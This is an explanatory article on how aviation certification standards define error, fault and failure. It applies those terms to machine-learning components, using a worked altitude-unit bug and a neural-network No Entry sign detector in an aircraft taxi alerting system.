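# Error, fault and failure in airborne software with machine-learning constituents

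## Error, fault, failure and item in the airborne standards

Airborne software runs on an aircraft's own computers, where it operates the autopilot, manages the engines and draws the figures on the cockpit displays. Before an airliner may carry passengers, its manufacturer must satisfy an aviation authority that the aircraft's systems are safe. That authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. For software, manufacturers usually satisfy the authority by following a family of industry standards developed around programs that people write line by line.

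The standards rest on a causal chain. A person makes a mistake, called an error, which leaves a fault in the software. The fault may cause a failure, and the failure may endanger the aircraft. The remedy is therefore to find and correct errors before the aircraft flies.

This account fits machine learning less well, because a machine-learning program learns its behaviour from examples and can give a wrong output even when nobody can identify a defective line of code. Whether such an output counts as a failure, and whose error caused it, depends partly on the established meanings of these words, which differ between branches of engineering.

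### The four documents

The standards organisation SAE International publishes ARP4754B and ARP4761A. ARP4754B covers the development of the whole aircraft and its systems, which are sets of parts that together perform a function such as supplying electrical power. Its purpose, according to the aviation news outlet The Air Current, is to identify development errors in the design and limit their effects. ARP4761A covers safety assessment, in which analysts list the aircraft's functions, work out what would follow if each one went wrong, and later check that the finished design meets the resulting safety targets. Another standards organisation, RTCA, publishes DO-178C, which covers software, and DO-254, which covers electronic hardware.

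Software can go wrong without stopping. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, writes in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that malfunction and unintended function are often more serious than loss of function. For example, pilots notice when an altimeter goes blank, but they may believe one that shows the wrong altitude.

Development starts with the aircraft and works down to individual hardware and software items. In *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, Grazebrook (2025) of Airbus describes ARP4754B as the system-level process that leads into DO-178C. The system's designers pass requirements down to each item, which has a defined boundary, and the item's developers build it under DO-254 if it is hardware or DO-178C if it is software. A box in the avionics bay may hold several items, such as a processor board and the program that runs on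 it.

None of the four documents is law. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on the safety rule for the systems of large aeroplanes, lists ARP4754, DO-178 and DO-254 among the acceptable guidelines. An applicant may propose another method.

### From failure condition to assurance level

A safety assessment starts from failure conditions. The circular defines a failure condition as a condition that affects the aeroplane, its occupants or other people, and to which one or more failures or errors have contributed. The analyst must consider the phase of flight, adverse operating conditions and external events such as icing. Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that other industries call a failure condition a hazard.

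The FAA ranks failure conditions by severity, which determines how often a condition may occur and how rigorously engineers must develop anything that could cause it.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest tolerated average probability per flight hour | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ | A |
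| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | On the order of 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins or increase in crew workload | On the order of 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins or increase in workload | On the order of 10⁻³, for reference only | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers or cabin crew | No requirement | E |

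The probabilities are fleet averages. The FAA takes the number of times the condition is expected to occur over the operating life of all aeroplanes of the type and divides it by their expected total flight hours. For a hypothetical type that will log 50 million hours, a rate of 10⁻⁹ gives 0.05 expected occurrences, a rate of 10⁻⁷ gives five and a rate of 10⁻⁵ gives 500. The first two results fit the FAA's verbal definitions, under which a catastrophic condition is not expected in the life of the whole fleet and a hazardous one may arise a few times. Pai calls such an upper limit on probability a quantitative safety objective.

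The last column of the table concerns people's work. The FAA defines development assurance as all the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. The development assurance level (DAL) sets how much of this work a project must do. Engineers assign a level to each aircraft function and then to each item, whose level is called an IDAL. According to the Australian military regulator, DASA, the level for software depends on the worst credible failure condition to which the software could contribute. Higher levels add objectives across planning, requirements, development, verification and version control.

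### A wrong unit on its way to the cockpit

The DO-178C glossary defines each term in the causal chain from error to fault to failure. Hannan (2015), in *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, quoted the entries on a mailing list for system-safety engineers. An error, with respect to software, is "a mistake in requirements, design, or code". A fault is "a manifestation of an error in software", and if it occurs it may cause a failure. A failure is the inability of a system or one of its components "to perform a required function within specified limits", and it may occur when the system encounters a fault. Hannan adds that EASA changed a couple of the definitions very slightly in its own memoranda.

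An ordinary bug shows how the entries connect. Suppose a cockpit display takes altitude from a main sensor and, if that sensor drops out, from a backup. The engineer who writes the software requirements consults an outdated interface document and records that the backup sends metres, when it actually sends feet. This is the error, and it occurs before any software exists.

The programmer follows the requirement and writes code that multiplies the backup's value by 3.281 to turn metres into feet. The needless multiplication is the fault. Tests of the code against its requirement will pass, because the code does what the requirement asks. Only checking the requirement against the real sensor would expose the mistake.

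For years the main sensor works and the fault has no effect. Then the main sensor stops working at 3,000 feet, the display switches to the backup, and the crew see 9,843 feet. This is a failure, because the display system is not showing altitude within its specified limits. The failure condition is the effect on the flight, which is that a crew in cloud believe they are almost 7,000 feet higher than they are. Its severity depends on matters outside the software, such as whether another instrument would warn them in time. If the analysts classify it as hazardous, the developers must develop the display software to the rigour of level B.

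The standard is not entirely clear about where the fault is. Hannan describes a diagram in DO-178C in which a latent error "in the data or executable code" may appear as a fault at the software's boundary, then as a failure at the system's boundary. By that account, the needless multiplication is still a latent error, and the fault is the wrong number the program outputs. The glossary entry for failure suggests instead that the multiplication is the fault, since a system can only encounter a fault that is already there. ELISA, a Linux Foundation project on safety-critical uses of Linux, has a more definite glossary entry, which defines a fault as an imperfection or deficiency in a work product. The choice matters little for the altitude bug, because an investigator would reach the same line of code under either reading.

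### The same bug in other vocabularies

Engineers who follow ARP4754B and ARP4761A are usually working to satisfy the rule that the FAA's circular explains, so the circular's definitions matter at system level. In the circular, "error" covers omissions and wrong actions by flight crew or maintenance staff as well as development errors. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1* (1982) already defined an error broadly, as a mistake in specification, design, production, maintenance or operation. The current circular's list of definitions has no entry for "fault", although the text refers to fault trees and fault containment.

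The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a component "no longer functions as intended", which includes malfunction as well as loss. According to a note, errors may cause failures but are not themselves failures. The wording suits a part that once worked and then broke, whereas the altitude code was wrong from the day it was written. The phrase "as intended" also sets a different test from DO-178C's "specified limits". The display program strictly meets its written specification, so an engineer who applies the specified limits to the item alone finds nothing wrong, while one who asks what the designers intended finds a malfunction. The two tests agree at system level, where the specification calls for a correct altitude.

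The meaning of "error" changes further outside aviation. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, takes a definition from the 2017 edition of ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, an international vocabulary of systems and software engineering. Under this definition, an error is either a human action that produces an incorrect result or an erroneous state of the system. Her entries for fault and failure are close to the wording that Hannan quotes from DO-178C, which is some evidence that he quoted it correctly.

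The computer scientists Jean-Claude Laprie and Algirdas Avizienis founded a tradition in dependability research that keeps only the second sense. Feinbube, Tröger and Polze (2016) set out its terms in *The landscape of software failure cause models*. A failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error". Because a fault is defined by its role as a cause, an investigator may apply the term to the bad line of code or to whatever caused it to be written. Feinbube and colleagues note that "error" in the IEEE's software glossary corresponds to "fault" in this tradition.

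| What happened | DO-178C | FAA circular | ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 | Laprie and Avizienis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer records metres for a sensor that sends feet | Error | Error | Error | Fault |
| The code multiplies a value that is already in feet | Fault | No defined term | Fault | Fault |
| In flight, the program's memory holds 9,843 where 3,000 is right | No separate term | No defined term | Error | Error |
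| The display shows 9,843 feet | Failure | Failure | Failure | Failure |

Only the last row is uniform. The third row is the most likely to mislead, because a dependability researcher who reports an "error" may mean a wrong value in memory, while a certification engineer will take it to mean a mistake in somebody's work. Both uses appear in the literature on machine learning in aircraft. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and the car industry, adopts Laprie's "fault" and warns that it will sometimes use "fault" and "error" interchangeably.

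These terms are hard to apply consistently even when they are carefully defined. Feinbube and colleagues collected 156 papers that model the causes of software failure, and two of the researchers independently labelled each paper according to whether it dealt with faults, the conditions that activate faults, errors or failures. The two had agreed on definitions beforehand, but their first labels still differed for 73 papers. The labels did overlap, and some of the differences were slips. A large share of the papers dealt only with defects in source code. Few modelled activating conditions, such as the switch to the backup sensor, or the wrong states that follow.

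### Process rigour in place of a failure rate

Hardware can break down because a solder joint wears and cracks or because radiation upsets a component. Engineers call these failures random. Identical parts break down at different times, so an engineer can observe many of them and calculate a rate. If two independent display channels each have a probability of 10⁻⁵ of breaking down during a flight, the probability of losing both is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. Redundancy is therefore effective against random failures.

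The altitude bug behaves differently. If both channels run the same program and both switch to the backup sensor, both show 9,843 feet, and the second channel adds no protection. Replacing the display would not help either, because the new unit carries the same code. Failures like this are systematic. Khlaaf cites ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, as saying that a systematic software failure has a definite cause, which can be removed only by changing the design, the documentation or another relevant factor. The FAA's circular addresses the loss of independence by defining a single failure to include any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent, and no single failure may lead to a catastrophic condition.

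The FAA accepts that exhaustive tests and direct inspection can find the bugs in simple systems. For complex ones, it regards exhaustive testing as either impossible, because nobody can determine all the states of the system, or impractical, because there are too many tests. Even a small routine with two 32-bit inputs has 2⁶⁴ possible input combinations, and a machine that tried a billion of them every second would need about 585 years. The FAA's alternative is development assurance, with a rigour that matches the severity of what could go wrong.

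The physical hardware of a computer receives a share of the quantitative safety objective, which the safety assessment must show it meets, while software receives a DAL and no failure rate. According to Pai (2025), the programmable aspects of hardware are treated like software because their logic can also contain design mistakes, and the prevailing guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for both. Ellims (2015), in *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, recalls a discussion with the heads of an FAA certification panel. By his account, the FAA does not believe that anyone can reliably calculate a failure rate for software, and it applies the figure of 10⁻⁹ to hardware only. This report is second-hand, but it agrees with Pai's description and with Hannan, who writes that nobody attempts to quantify software's contribution to a failure condition.

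Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld, whose message to the mailing list Hannan was answering, did not think this coherent. He argued that certification rules for large aeroplanes set numerical limits on the dangerous failures of equipment, and that software largely determines what much of that equipment does, so a limit on the equipment is inevitably a limit on the software. If nobody can show that software meets such a limit, Ladkin concluded, the standards require the impossible and should be rewritten. C. Michael Holloway, another member of the list, doubted that research on software failure rates would ever produce useful results, and Hannan saw no need to rewrite the standards.

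Ladkin's logic is hard to fault. If misleading altitude may occur no more than once in ten million flight hours, and the software can cause it alone, then the software must cause it no more often than that, whether or not anybody measures it. A bug does have a frequency, since the main sensor drops out at some rate and the wrong multiplication follows each time. Certification practice does without this frequency and relies on severity instead. As Pai explains, the severity of the same failure condition determines both the DAL and the quantitative safety objective, and no formula converts level B into a probability. Confidence that rigorous development leaves few dangerous bugs takes the place of a calculation. Whether a trained model should have its own failure probability is a separate dispute, in which the regulators lean towards giving it one.

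### Terms from machine learning

An ML model is the function that training produces. People choose its architecture, and the training procedure sets its parameters, which are numbers. In the altitude program, a person put the factor 3.281 into the code because of a written requirement. A neural network may contain millions of such factors, and no requirement mentions any one of them.

Training is the search for good parameter values. In supervised learning, the kind on which aviation has concentrated, the developers collect inputs x₁ to xₙ and attach the right answer uᵢ to each, for instance camera images in which people have marked the aeroplanes, birds and drones. With θ for the parameters and h_θ for the model's function, the procedure adjusts θ to lower the average loss on these examples,

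(1/n) Σ L(h_θ(xᵢ), uᵢ),

where L is a score that grows as the model's answer departs from the right one. When training ends, the developers freeze the parameters. The first version of ARP6983/ED-324, a draft standard for machine learning in aircraft from a joint group of SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE, would cover only frozen models from supervised learning, according to The Air Current. The draft also has a unit called the ML constituent, which groups a model with the data processing needed to run it.

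Delseny and colleagues call machine-learning algorithms fundamentally stochastic, while Pai calls a frozen model deterministic. Both descriptions can hold if the randomness is in the learning, where a different sample of examples would have led to different parameters. Once frozen, the model always gives the same output for the same input, so its wrong outputs are systematic, like those of the altitude program.

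The operational design domain (ODD) describes the inputs and conditions in which the model is meant to work. Khlaaf traces the idea to automated driving, where it defines the conditions under which a vehicle should behave properly. For a camera that looks for other aircraft, an ODD might give ranges for daylight, cloud, distance and closing speed. In Pai's view, the developers also need to characterise how often each kind of input occurs. For example, a model that performs badly in low sun is a bigger problem on routes where low sun is common.

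Delseny and colleagues distinguish the machine-learning sense of "error" from Laprie's. They list three errors, each a distance between two functions. Approximation error arises because the chosen architecture may be unable to express the true relation between inputs and answers. Estimation error, which they also call generalisation error, arises because the training examples are only a sample. Optimisation error arises because the search may stop short of the best parameters. More commonly, "generalisation error" means the trained model's expected loss on inputs drawn from the distribution it will meet in service. All of these quantities can be greater than zero even when nobody on the project has made a mistake. The unambiguous term for a mistake in requirements, design or code is "development error".

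## Tracing a wrong output of a trained model back to a mistake

An investigator can trace a false altitude on a cockpit display back to a faulty multiplication in the code, and from there to an engineer who used an outdated document. With a trained model, the investigator can take some of the same steps but may find neither a defective instruction nor a person who did anything wrong.

### A system that watches for No Entry signs

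Airports put up No Entry signs where aircraft must not go, for instance at the wrong end of a one-way taxiway. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*, studied a system that looks for hazards of this kind with a neural network while the aircraft taxis. In the version that Pai adapted from theirs, an alert passes through five stages:

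1. A forward-facing video camera on the aircraft films the scene ahead.
2. Pre-processing software turns the video into still images of the same type as those on which the developers trained the network.
3. The detector, a deep convolutional neural network (a common design for image recognition), outputs a detection or a non-detection for each image.
4. The confirmation logic, which is ordinary code, collects twelve consecutive outputs and confirms a sign if enough of them are detections, in any order.
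5. A controller receives the confirmation and sends an alert to the flight warning system, which warns the crew.

The controller can also apply the brakes, but Pai leaves automatic braking out of the analysis.

Pai assumes a taxiing speed of up to 30 knots (15.4 metres per second) and detection from no more than 85 metres away. At 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction and another 20 while it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. That leaves the system about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the twelve images.

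Both loss and malfunction of the alert have minor severity, since the crew should be looking for the signs themselves and the alert helps only if they are distracted. Minor severity means level D, but the level would be higher if more depended on the network. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), which describes a related detector, considers a variant that feeds fully autonomous taxiing and suggests level A or B for it, depending on the aircraft category.

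### One missed sign, worked backwards

Suppose an aircraft with this system taxis at dusk after rain. The crew are studying a chart, a No Entry sign stands ahead, and glare from the wet concrete washes out part of it. The detector finds the sign in four of the twelve images. The confirmation logic needs six detections under Pai's requirements, so it does not confirm the sign. No alert sounds, and the aircraft rolls past the sign.

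The first steps of the trace are easy. The controller sent no alert because it received no confirmation, and the confirmation logic withheld the confirmation because it counted four detections, fewer than the six required. Both behaved as specified, and the threshold in the code matches the requirement. If a programmer had typed nine instead of six, and the detector had found the sign in seven images, the investigator could have traced the failure to a fault in the code, the nine, and to the programmer's error in typing it. The pre-processing also delivered the images in the right form.

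The detector's eight wrong outputs are as repeatable as the altitude bug because the model is frozen, but the defect has no specific location. The code that runs the network multiplies and adds correctly. That leaves only the parameters, and nobody can say that any one of them has the wrong value.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) observes that people cannot interpret a deep network's parameters, which limits direct trace links between requirements and implementation. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), a study of the car industry's safety standard, points out that training twice on the same data may produce networks that differ greatly in structure even if they behave alike. If very different sets of parameters do the job equally well, no single parameter value is right or wrong by itself.

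The nearest thing to a fault is a set of inputs. Let f be the model's function and g the true function, which gives the right answer for every image. The model is defective on the set

{x : f(x) ≠ g(x)}.

Nobody can list the members of this set, so developers cannot correct it as directly as a programmer deletes a needless multiplication. As Pai notes, g is usually unknown, and developers have the right answers only for the images that people have labelled. Adjusting the parameters to remove the eight images from the set may add others.

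The investigator might look next for the design behind the parameters. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes how DO-178C works down from the overall intent through high-level requirements to low-level requirements detailed enough to guide the coding. No person writes this lowest level for a network. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting from the SAE International and EUROCAE joint committee on machine learning, describes a low-level design "developed by the machine" and not directly traceable to functional needs. Luettig and colleagues instead treat the training images as the low-level requirements. Delseny and colleagues also suggest that engineers could treat the data, along with the model's structure and parameters, as detailed requirements.

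Investigators therefore turn to the data, where they may find the mistake. If the team photographed wet taxiways only at noon, for example, the model may be unreliable on wet taxiways at other times of day, and the wrong output can be traced through that weakness to the team's omission.

But if the ODD includes rain and dusk, the team collected such images in the right proportion, the labels are correct and the model passed its tests, the miss may come simply from the finite number of training examples. Training had to extend a pattern from those examples to other images, and it did so wrongly for these eight. This kind of generalisation error can remain even when nobody has made a mistake.

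Delseny and colleagues accept that the outputs of a learned component will generally be "erroneous" by construction. Within the design process, they therefore reserve "fault" for a human action or choice that could affect safety. Their example is a designer who sets all of a network's initial weights to zero, which makes the neurons in a layer learn the same thing. They hoped to trace each such choice to its effect on system safety, but found this intractable because training is so opaque and complex. Instead, they traced the effects on intermediate properties such as robustness.

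An investigator who works backwards has the same problem. Retraining from another random starting point might remove the eight misses and introduce others elsewhere, yet nobody would call the original starting point a mistake. A choice is therefore not an error merely because a different one would have prevented the miss.

### Whether one miss is a failure

Whether the missed sign is a failure in DO-178C's sense depends on the specified limits, which take different forms at different levels of the braking system.

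| Level | What happened | Limit at this level | Is it a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | The detector misses the sign | On average, no more than one missed image in ten | One miss breaks no limit |
| Twelve images | The confirmation logic does not confirm the sign | A ceiling on the average probability of an unconfirmed sign | One unconfirmed sign breaks no limit |
| Alert | The crew receive no warning | A warning when the aircraft nears a prohibited area | Yes |

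A limit on an average applies to a long run of outputs, so no single output can break it. But the alert did not perform its function, which was to warn this crew about this sign.

The table depends on how engineers word the requirements. A hardware part with a tolerated failure rate still fails each time it breaks, even within that rate, because the rate is separate from the requirement, which describes what the part must do. Engineers could likewise require the detector to find the sign in every image and tolerate a certain probability of failure, and then each missed image would be a failure. Pai does something similar by counting every incorrect response in a model's probability of failure. By that count, a detector that misses one image in ten fails on each of those images, even while it meets its requirement.

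Analysts can classify even a missing alert differently. Pai says that Dmitriev and colleagues treated it as a loss of the alerting function. Pai considers this incorrect and calls the missing alert a malfunction, since the braking system and the flight warning system can both be operating when it happens. The distinction matters in practice because a self-test may reveal a dead unit to the crew, while a working unit that misses a sign gives no indication that it has done so.

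Aviation already tolerates some inaccuracy of this kind. Luettig and colleagues cite satellite navigation, which must meet a certain accuracy with 95% probability, so one position outside the limit does not mean that the receiver is broken. They caution that even if tests show that a model recognises an object with the required 98% probability, the designers must still make sure that the other 2% does not compromise safety, including on untested data. In the braking system, the confirmation logic can handle isolated misses but not glare that spoils eight images in a row.

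### Looking harder for the mistake

One response to the missed sign is to keep the existing causal chain and attribute the mistake to the requirements, the ODD or the data. The definition of error in ARP4761A, which Luettig and colleagues quote, covers this because it includes an "omitted or incorrect action by a manufacturer". Under this definition, a team that never photographs wet taxiways at dusk has made an error even if everything it wrote down is true.

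Pai applies the same reasoning to robustness, a model's ability to cope with abnormal or slightly altered inputs. Machine-learning researchers usually treat robustness separately from generalisation. Pai contends that model failures in general, and especially those on disturbed or abnormal inputs, stem from an inadequate definition of the ODD and of how often each kind of input occurs. DO-178C sets a precedent by treating a lack of robustness in ordinary software as an inadequacy in the requirements. If the developers left glare out of the ODD, they made the same kind of mistake as an engineer who forgets to specify what a display should do when a sensor drops out.

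This is convincing for glare that nobody thought of, and less so for glare that the ODD describes and the training images include. Pai proposes to divide the generalisation error into two parts,

R = R⁽ʳ⁾ + R⁽ᵍ⁾,

where R⁽ʳ⁾ covers failures from a lack of robustness and R⁽ᵍ⁾ covers the remainder, which comes from inadequate generalisation to unseen inputs. A better ODD should reduce R⁽ʳ⁾. Even with a perfect ODD, R⁽ᵍ⁾ can stay above zero, because the training examples are still only a sample.

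Too little data is a mistake only if somebody could have known beforehand how much was enough. Luettig and colleagues found no reliable way to determine this when they tried to apply EASA's guidance to their own system, which identifies aircraft lights from their electrical behaviour. A defender of the existing chain can reply to any wrong output that the developers should have collected more images. But if every wrong output proves an omission, then careful and careless teams have both erred, and the word "error" no longer helps an assessor to tell them apart.

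Salay and colleagues have another reason for thinking that the car industry's existing methods of failure analysis should still work. They argue that machine learning has distinctive faults, which lie in the network's topology, the learning algorithm or the training set, but no distinctive failure modes. These faults can only increase the component's error rate, so that it gives an incorrect output for some input, and most ordinary software fails in that way too.

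Salay and colleagues are right about what happens after the detector, since the crew get no alert whether the missed detection comes from a bug or from a gap in the training images. However, in a report for the FAA on a system that aligns aircraft with the runway, Paul, Prince and colleagues refer to failure conditions "inherent to AI/ML's nature". This need not contradict Salay and colleagues, because a failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, and new uses of automation can have new effects even if the components fail in familiar ways.

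According to Salay and colleagues, drivers may overestimate an automated system and stop paying attention, which can cause harm without any malfunction. A flight crew might do the same, but the severity of a missed alert is minor only if the crew keeps looking for signs.

The argument does not establish that a fault lies behind every incorrect output. A fault can increase a model's error rate, but Salay and colleagues say in the same paper that a model typically has an error rate to begin with. They also regard a training set as a necessarily incomplete specification and suspect that nobody can fully specify a task such as recognising a pedestrian. They would accept partial specifications instead, such as a rule that rejects any "pedestrian" nine feet tall or more. A No Entry sign is easier to specify than a pedestrian because it has a standard design, but nobody can write down every way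 it might look to a camera at dusk.

### Insufficient performance as a separate cause

The car industry has a standard that addresses harm occurring without a fault. Delseny and colleagues recount that, during a revision of ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018, engineers recognised that a vehicle could violate a safety goal even though none of its systems had failed. The equipment might be unable to do what its designers intended in some conditions. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, deals with such limitations, including those of machine learning.

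Engineers who follow ISO 21448 classify driving scenarios as safe or unsafe and as known or unknown, and try to shrink the unsafe groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. In the standard's example of automatic emergency braking in cars, the developers estimate from field data how often rear-end collisions happen without the system, then work out how many kilometres of driving data they need to show that the hazardous event is rarer than that. On the taxiway, wet glare at dusk would be an unknown, unsafe scenario until the first miss revealed it. The developers could then add images or restrict the ODD before proving that a colleague had made a mistake.

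Pai applies a similar idea to aviation using a fault tree, a diagram in which analysts work down from a failure condition to the events that could cause it. By convention, the basic events with probabilities are hardware failures, and analysts leave out logic errors in ordinary software. Pai adds an event for insufficient performance of the learned component and acknowledges that this departs from convention.

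Luettig and colleagues explain that the safety standards need no change if the requirements process and development assurance can deal with the model, but that they need a method for calculating the model's reliability if analysts must also enter it in the fault tree. Researchers have not settled on such a method.

Changes after delivery strengthen the case for a separate cause. Luettig and colleagues describe data drift, in which the inputs in service come to differ from the data for which the developers established the model's performance, for example if an airport replaces its signs with brighter ones. The component can then fail even if its developers designed and implemented it perfectly. Luettig and colleagues compare this to hardware failure because it happens by chance over time, although ageing is not the only reason for it.

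Bad luck in sampling and a careless choice of images both raise the miss rate, and the rate alone does not distinguish them. A team that has not looked for its own mistakes could therefore attribute every miss to insufficient performance. EASA's definition of learning assurance, which Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, guards against this by requiring developers to find and correct errors in the learning process and requiring the result to meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance".

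Insufficient performance also cannot explain an individual miss, because it means that the rate of wrong outputs is higher than the tolerated rate. The eight missed images are evidence of it only if such misses turn out to be too common. If they are not, the event is neither a traceable mistake nor insufficient performance, and the investigator has to record it as one of the wrong outputs that the designers agreed to accept.

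### Whether the software standards apply at all

Delseny and colleagues go further, holding that software design standards "in their current form" do not apply to ML-based software and that the industry needs new ones. They note that ISO 26262 covers both random and systematic errors for hardware but only systematic ones for software, and they argue that learning involves both. A model can be wrong because the learning algorithm makes false assumptions (bias) or because training is sensitive to small fluctuations in the training set (variance).

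Randomness is a weak basis for this conclusion, because it is in the training, not in the frozen model that the aircraft carries. Chance does affect which scenes the camera captures in service, but it also affected when the main sensor stopped working in the altitude case. Delseny and colleagues present this part of their work as unfinished and possibly inaccurate.

Specification gives the claim better support. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), a systematic review, argues that specification used to apply only to the code and must now also cover the data and the learning process. It concludes that most earlier standards do not apply to the new software. The missed sign supports this view at the lowest level of design, where DO-178C calls for written requirements and the developers have images instead.

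How much this matters depends on the assurance level. According to Luettig and colleagues, level D may require assurance only for the high-level requirements, while level C and above require it for requirements at every level. A level D team could therefore state what the detector must achieve and test whether it does, without accounting for the parameters.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report a level D precedent in which the FAA agreed with Collins Aerospace on a means of compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The FAA worked within its existing certification framework but considered new forms of evidence, including descriptions of the training data. The case suggests that the framework can accommodate a simple learned function, but not that DO-178C alone is enough.

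Delseny and colleagues also limit their claim, accepting that existing standards can govern the coding of a finished model, the production of its hardware and the integration of the two. For the model, they compare its uncertainty with the risk the system can accept. If the uncertainty is much smaller, only engineering mistakes matter and the existing standards are enough. If the two are similar, developers must control both the uncertainty and engineering mistakes. If the uncertainty is much larger, rigorous development cannot make up the difference, and the system needs a safeguard that is independent of the model.

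A detector that misses one image in ten needs such a safeguard. The confirmation logic is only a partial safeguard, because all its information comes from the same detector. The independent safeguard in the braking system is the crew looking out of the window.

### The committee's correct-or-incorrect model

The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee, which began work in 2019, produced the aviation industry's formal analysis of the gap. Its first publication was *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (2021; SAE AIR6988, EUROCAE ER-022). The committee reviewed the standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems to establish, in SAE International's words, "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used".

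The answer, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, is that traditional development assurance is not sufficient on its own. This is a weaker claim than that the standards do not apply, and it is consistent with the committee's plan for ARP6983/ED-324. The existing standards would remain in force for ordinary items, and the new one would address what they do not cover in the learned part. The committee was aiming to publish the draft in June 2026, but EUROCAE's web page *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

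The committee's slides from August 2025 state that a deployed model is software and is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". This resembles the traditional view that code either meets its requirements or does not. The slides also state that safety in machine learning is synonymous with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This is hard to reconcile with the first statement because it allows a model to give wrong outputs as long as there are not too many.

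The statements agree if "correct" means that the model meets its requirements, including the threshold. A detector that misses one image in ten is then correct if the requirements allow that miss rate. Pai uses the word more strictly, for a model whose output is right for every possible input. Hardly any detector would meet that definition, so the committee presumably means that the model meets its requirements.

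Even on this reading, checking the detector differs from checking ordinary software. An engineer can check the altitude code by comparing a line with a requirement, but checks the detector by counting misses on a finite set of test images. Salay and colleagues warn that an error rate estimated this way carries only a statistical guarantee. A detector whose true miss rate is slightly too high may pass by luck and enter service as "correct and qualified".

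The committee also says that a correct model may have open problem reports, which are records of known problems that remain unresolved at approval. Suppose a detector misses 900 of 10,000 test images, which is within its limit of one in ten. Requiring a problem report for each of these misses would make the list too long to be of much use, but requiring none could let a cluster of misses on wet taxiways at dusk go unreported because the average is acceptable.

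## Setting the boundary: the ML constituent as a container of items or part of one

Developers must define where a learned part begins and ends before anyone can decide whether it has failed. In the braking system, it could end at the output of the neural network, which is a detection or a non-detection for each image, or one stage later at the confirmation logic, which gives a single answer for twelve images. This choice determines what the learned part must achieve, which standards govern the code around it, and which element has failed when the aircraft rolls past a sign without an alert.

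### Larger than an item, or smaller

In ARP6983/ED-324, the unit inside this boundary is the ML constituent. Draft 7 of the standard, as presented by SAE International and EUROCAE in August 2025, defines it as a bounded set of one or more ML models, together with "the ML data processing required for their execution". Developers may build it in hardware, software or both, and it counts as "a single entity for assurance purposes". At its boundary, engineers switch from the ordinary system development and safety processes to one written for machine learning.

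An ML constituent can take two forms. In category 1, it is a container of items, at least one of which implements a model, while ordinary software and hardware items handle the data. A camera system would fit this category if one program prepared the images, a second ran the network on a graphics processor, and a third processed the results.

In category 2, the constituent is only part of an item. A flight-planning program might contain thousands of lines of conventional code and a small network that estimates fuel burn. The network and the few lines of code that scale its inputs would form the constituent, and the whole program would be the item.

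EASA had introduced the term earlier, and on one reading its concept was simpler. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, Pai (2023) told a mailing list of system-safety engineers that EASA's ML constituent was equivalent, "for all intents and purposes", to an item in ARP4754 and ARP4761, except that it included one or more ML models. He was describing a proposed version of Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, a guidance document that the joint committee was trying to align its own standard with.

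EASA's wording partly supports this reading and partly supports another. In the final Issue 02 (2024), EASA refers in passing to the data sets for training "ML items". But Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as initially accepting only constituents that "do not include IDAL A or B" items, and a unit that includes items is a container, as in category 1.

Pai's equivalence makes most sense as a statement about the constituent's role. In a safety assessment, the constituent takes the place of an item, the lowest element to which analysts allocate requirements and a development assurance level (DAL). Pai treats the component this way in his 2025 paper on the braking system, where it groups several pieces of hardware and software but receives one DAL and one quantitative safety objective.

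Category 2 is harder to reconcile with the idea of an item, and it makes "failure" harder to define. If the fuel network outputs a negative number, the constituent has given a wrong output, but the surrounding program may reject the number and use a table instead, so the item still does its job. Seen from outside the item, the negative number was only a wrong value in the program's memory. In category 1, the same wrong value would pass from one item to another, where engineers can more easily specify limits for it and test it.

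### Five decisions on the braking system

The definition of the constituent and ordinary system development together lead to five decisions, which the braking system can illustrate.

The engineers start by allocating a function. The whole system must warn the crew when the aircraft nears a prohibited area. Pai gives the ML constituent only one part of that job, detecting and classifying No Entry signs. The controller decides whether to send an alert, and the flight warning system presents it. The analysts assess the failure conditions in the usual way, and SAE International and EUROCAE state that the new standard does not remove this step.

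Next, the engineers decide how much of the data processing belongs inside the constituent. The pre-processing clearly does, because the network needs the type of images it was trained on. The confirmation logic is less clear, and Draft 7's definition, read literally, might leave it out, since the network can run without anything to count its detections. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the constituent differently, as models and the associated input and output processing "that perform a specific function". On that description, the answer depends on the function the engineers allocated. If that function is to find a sign, the network cannot perform it alone, because it only labels single images. Pai therefore includes the confirmation logic, which he considers inseparable from sign detection. If the allocated function were to label images, the logic would stay outside.

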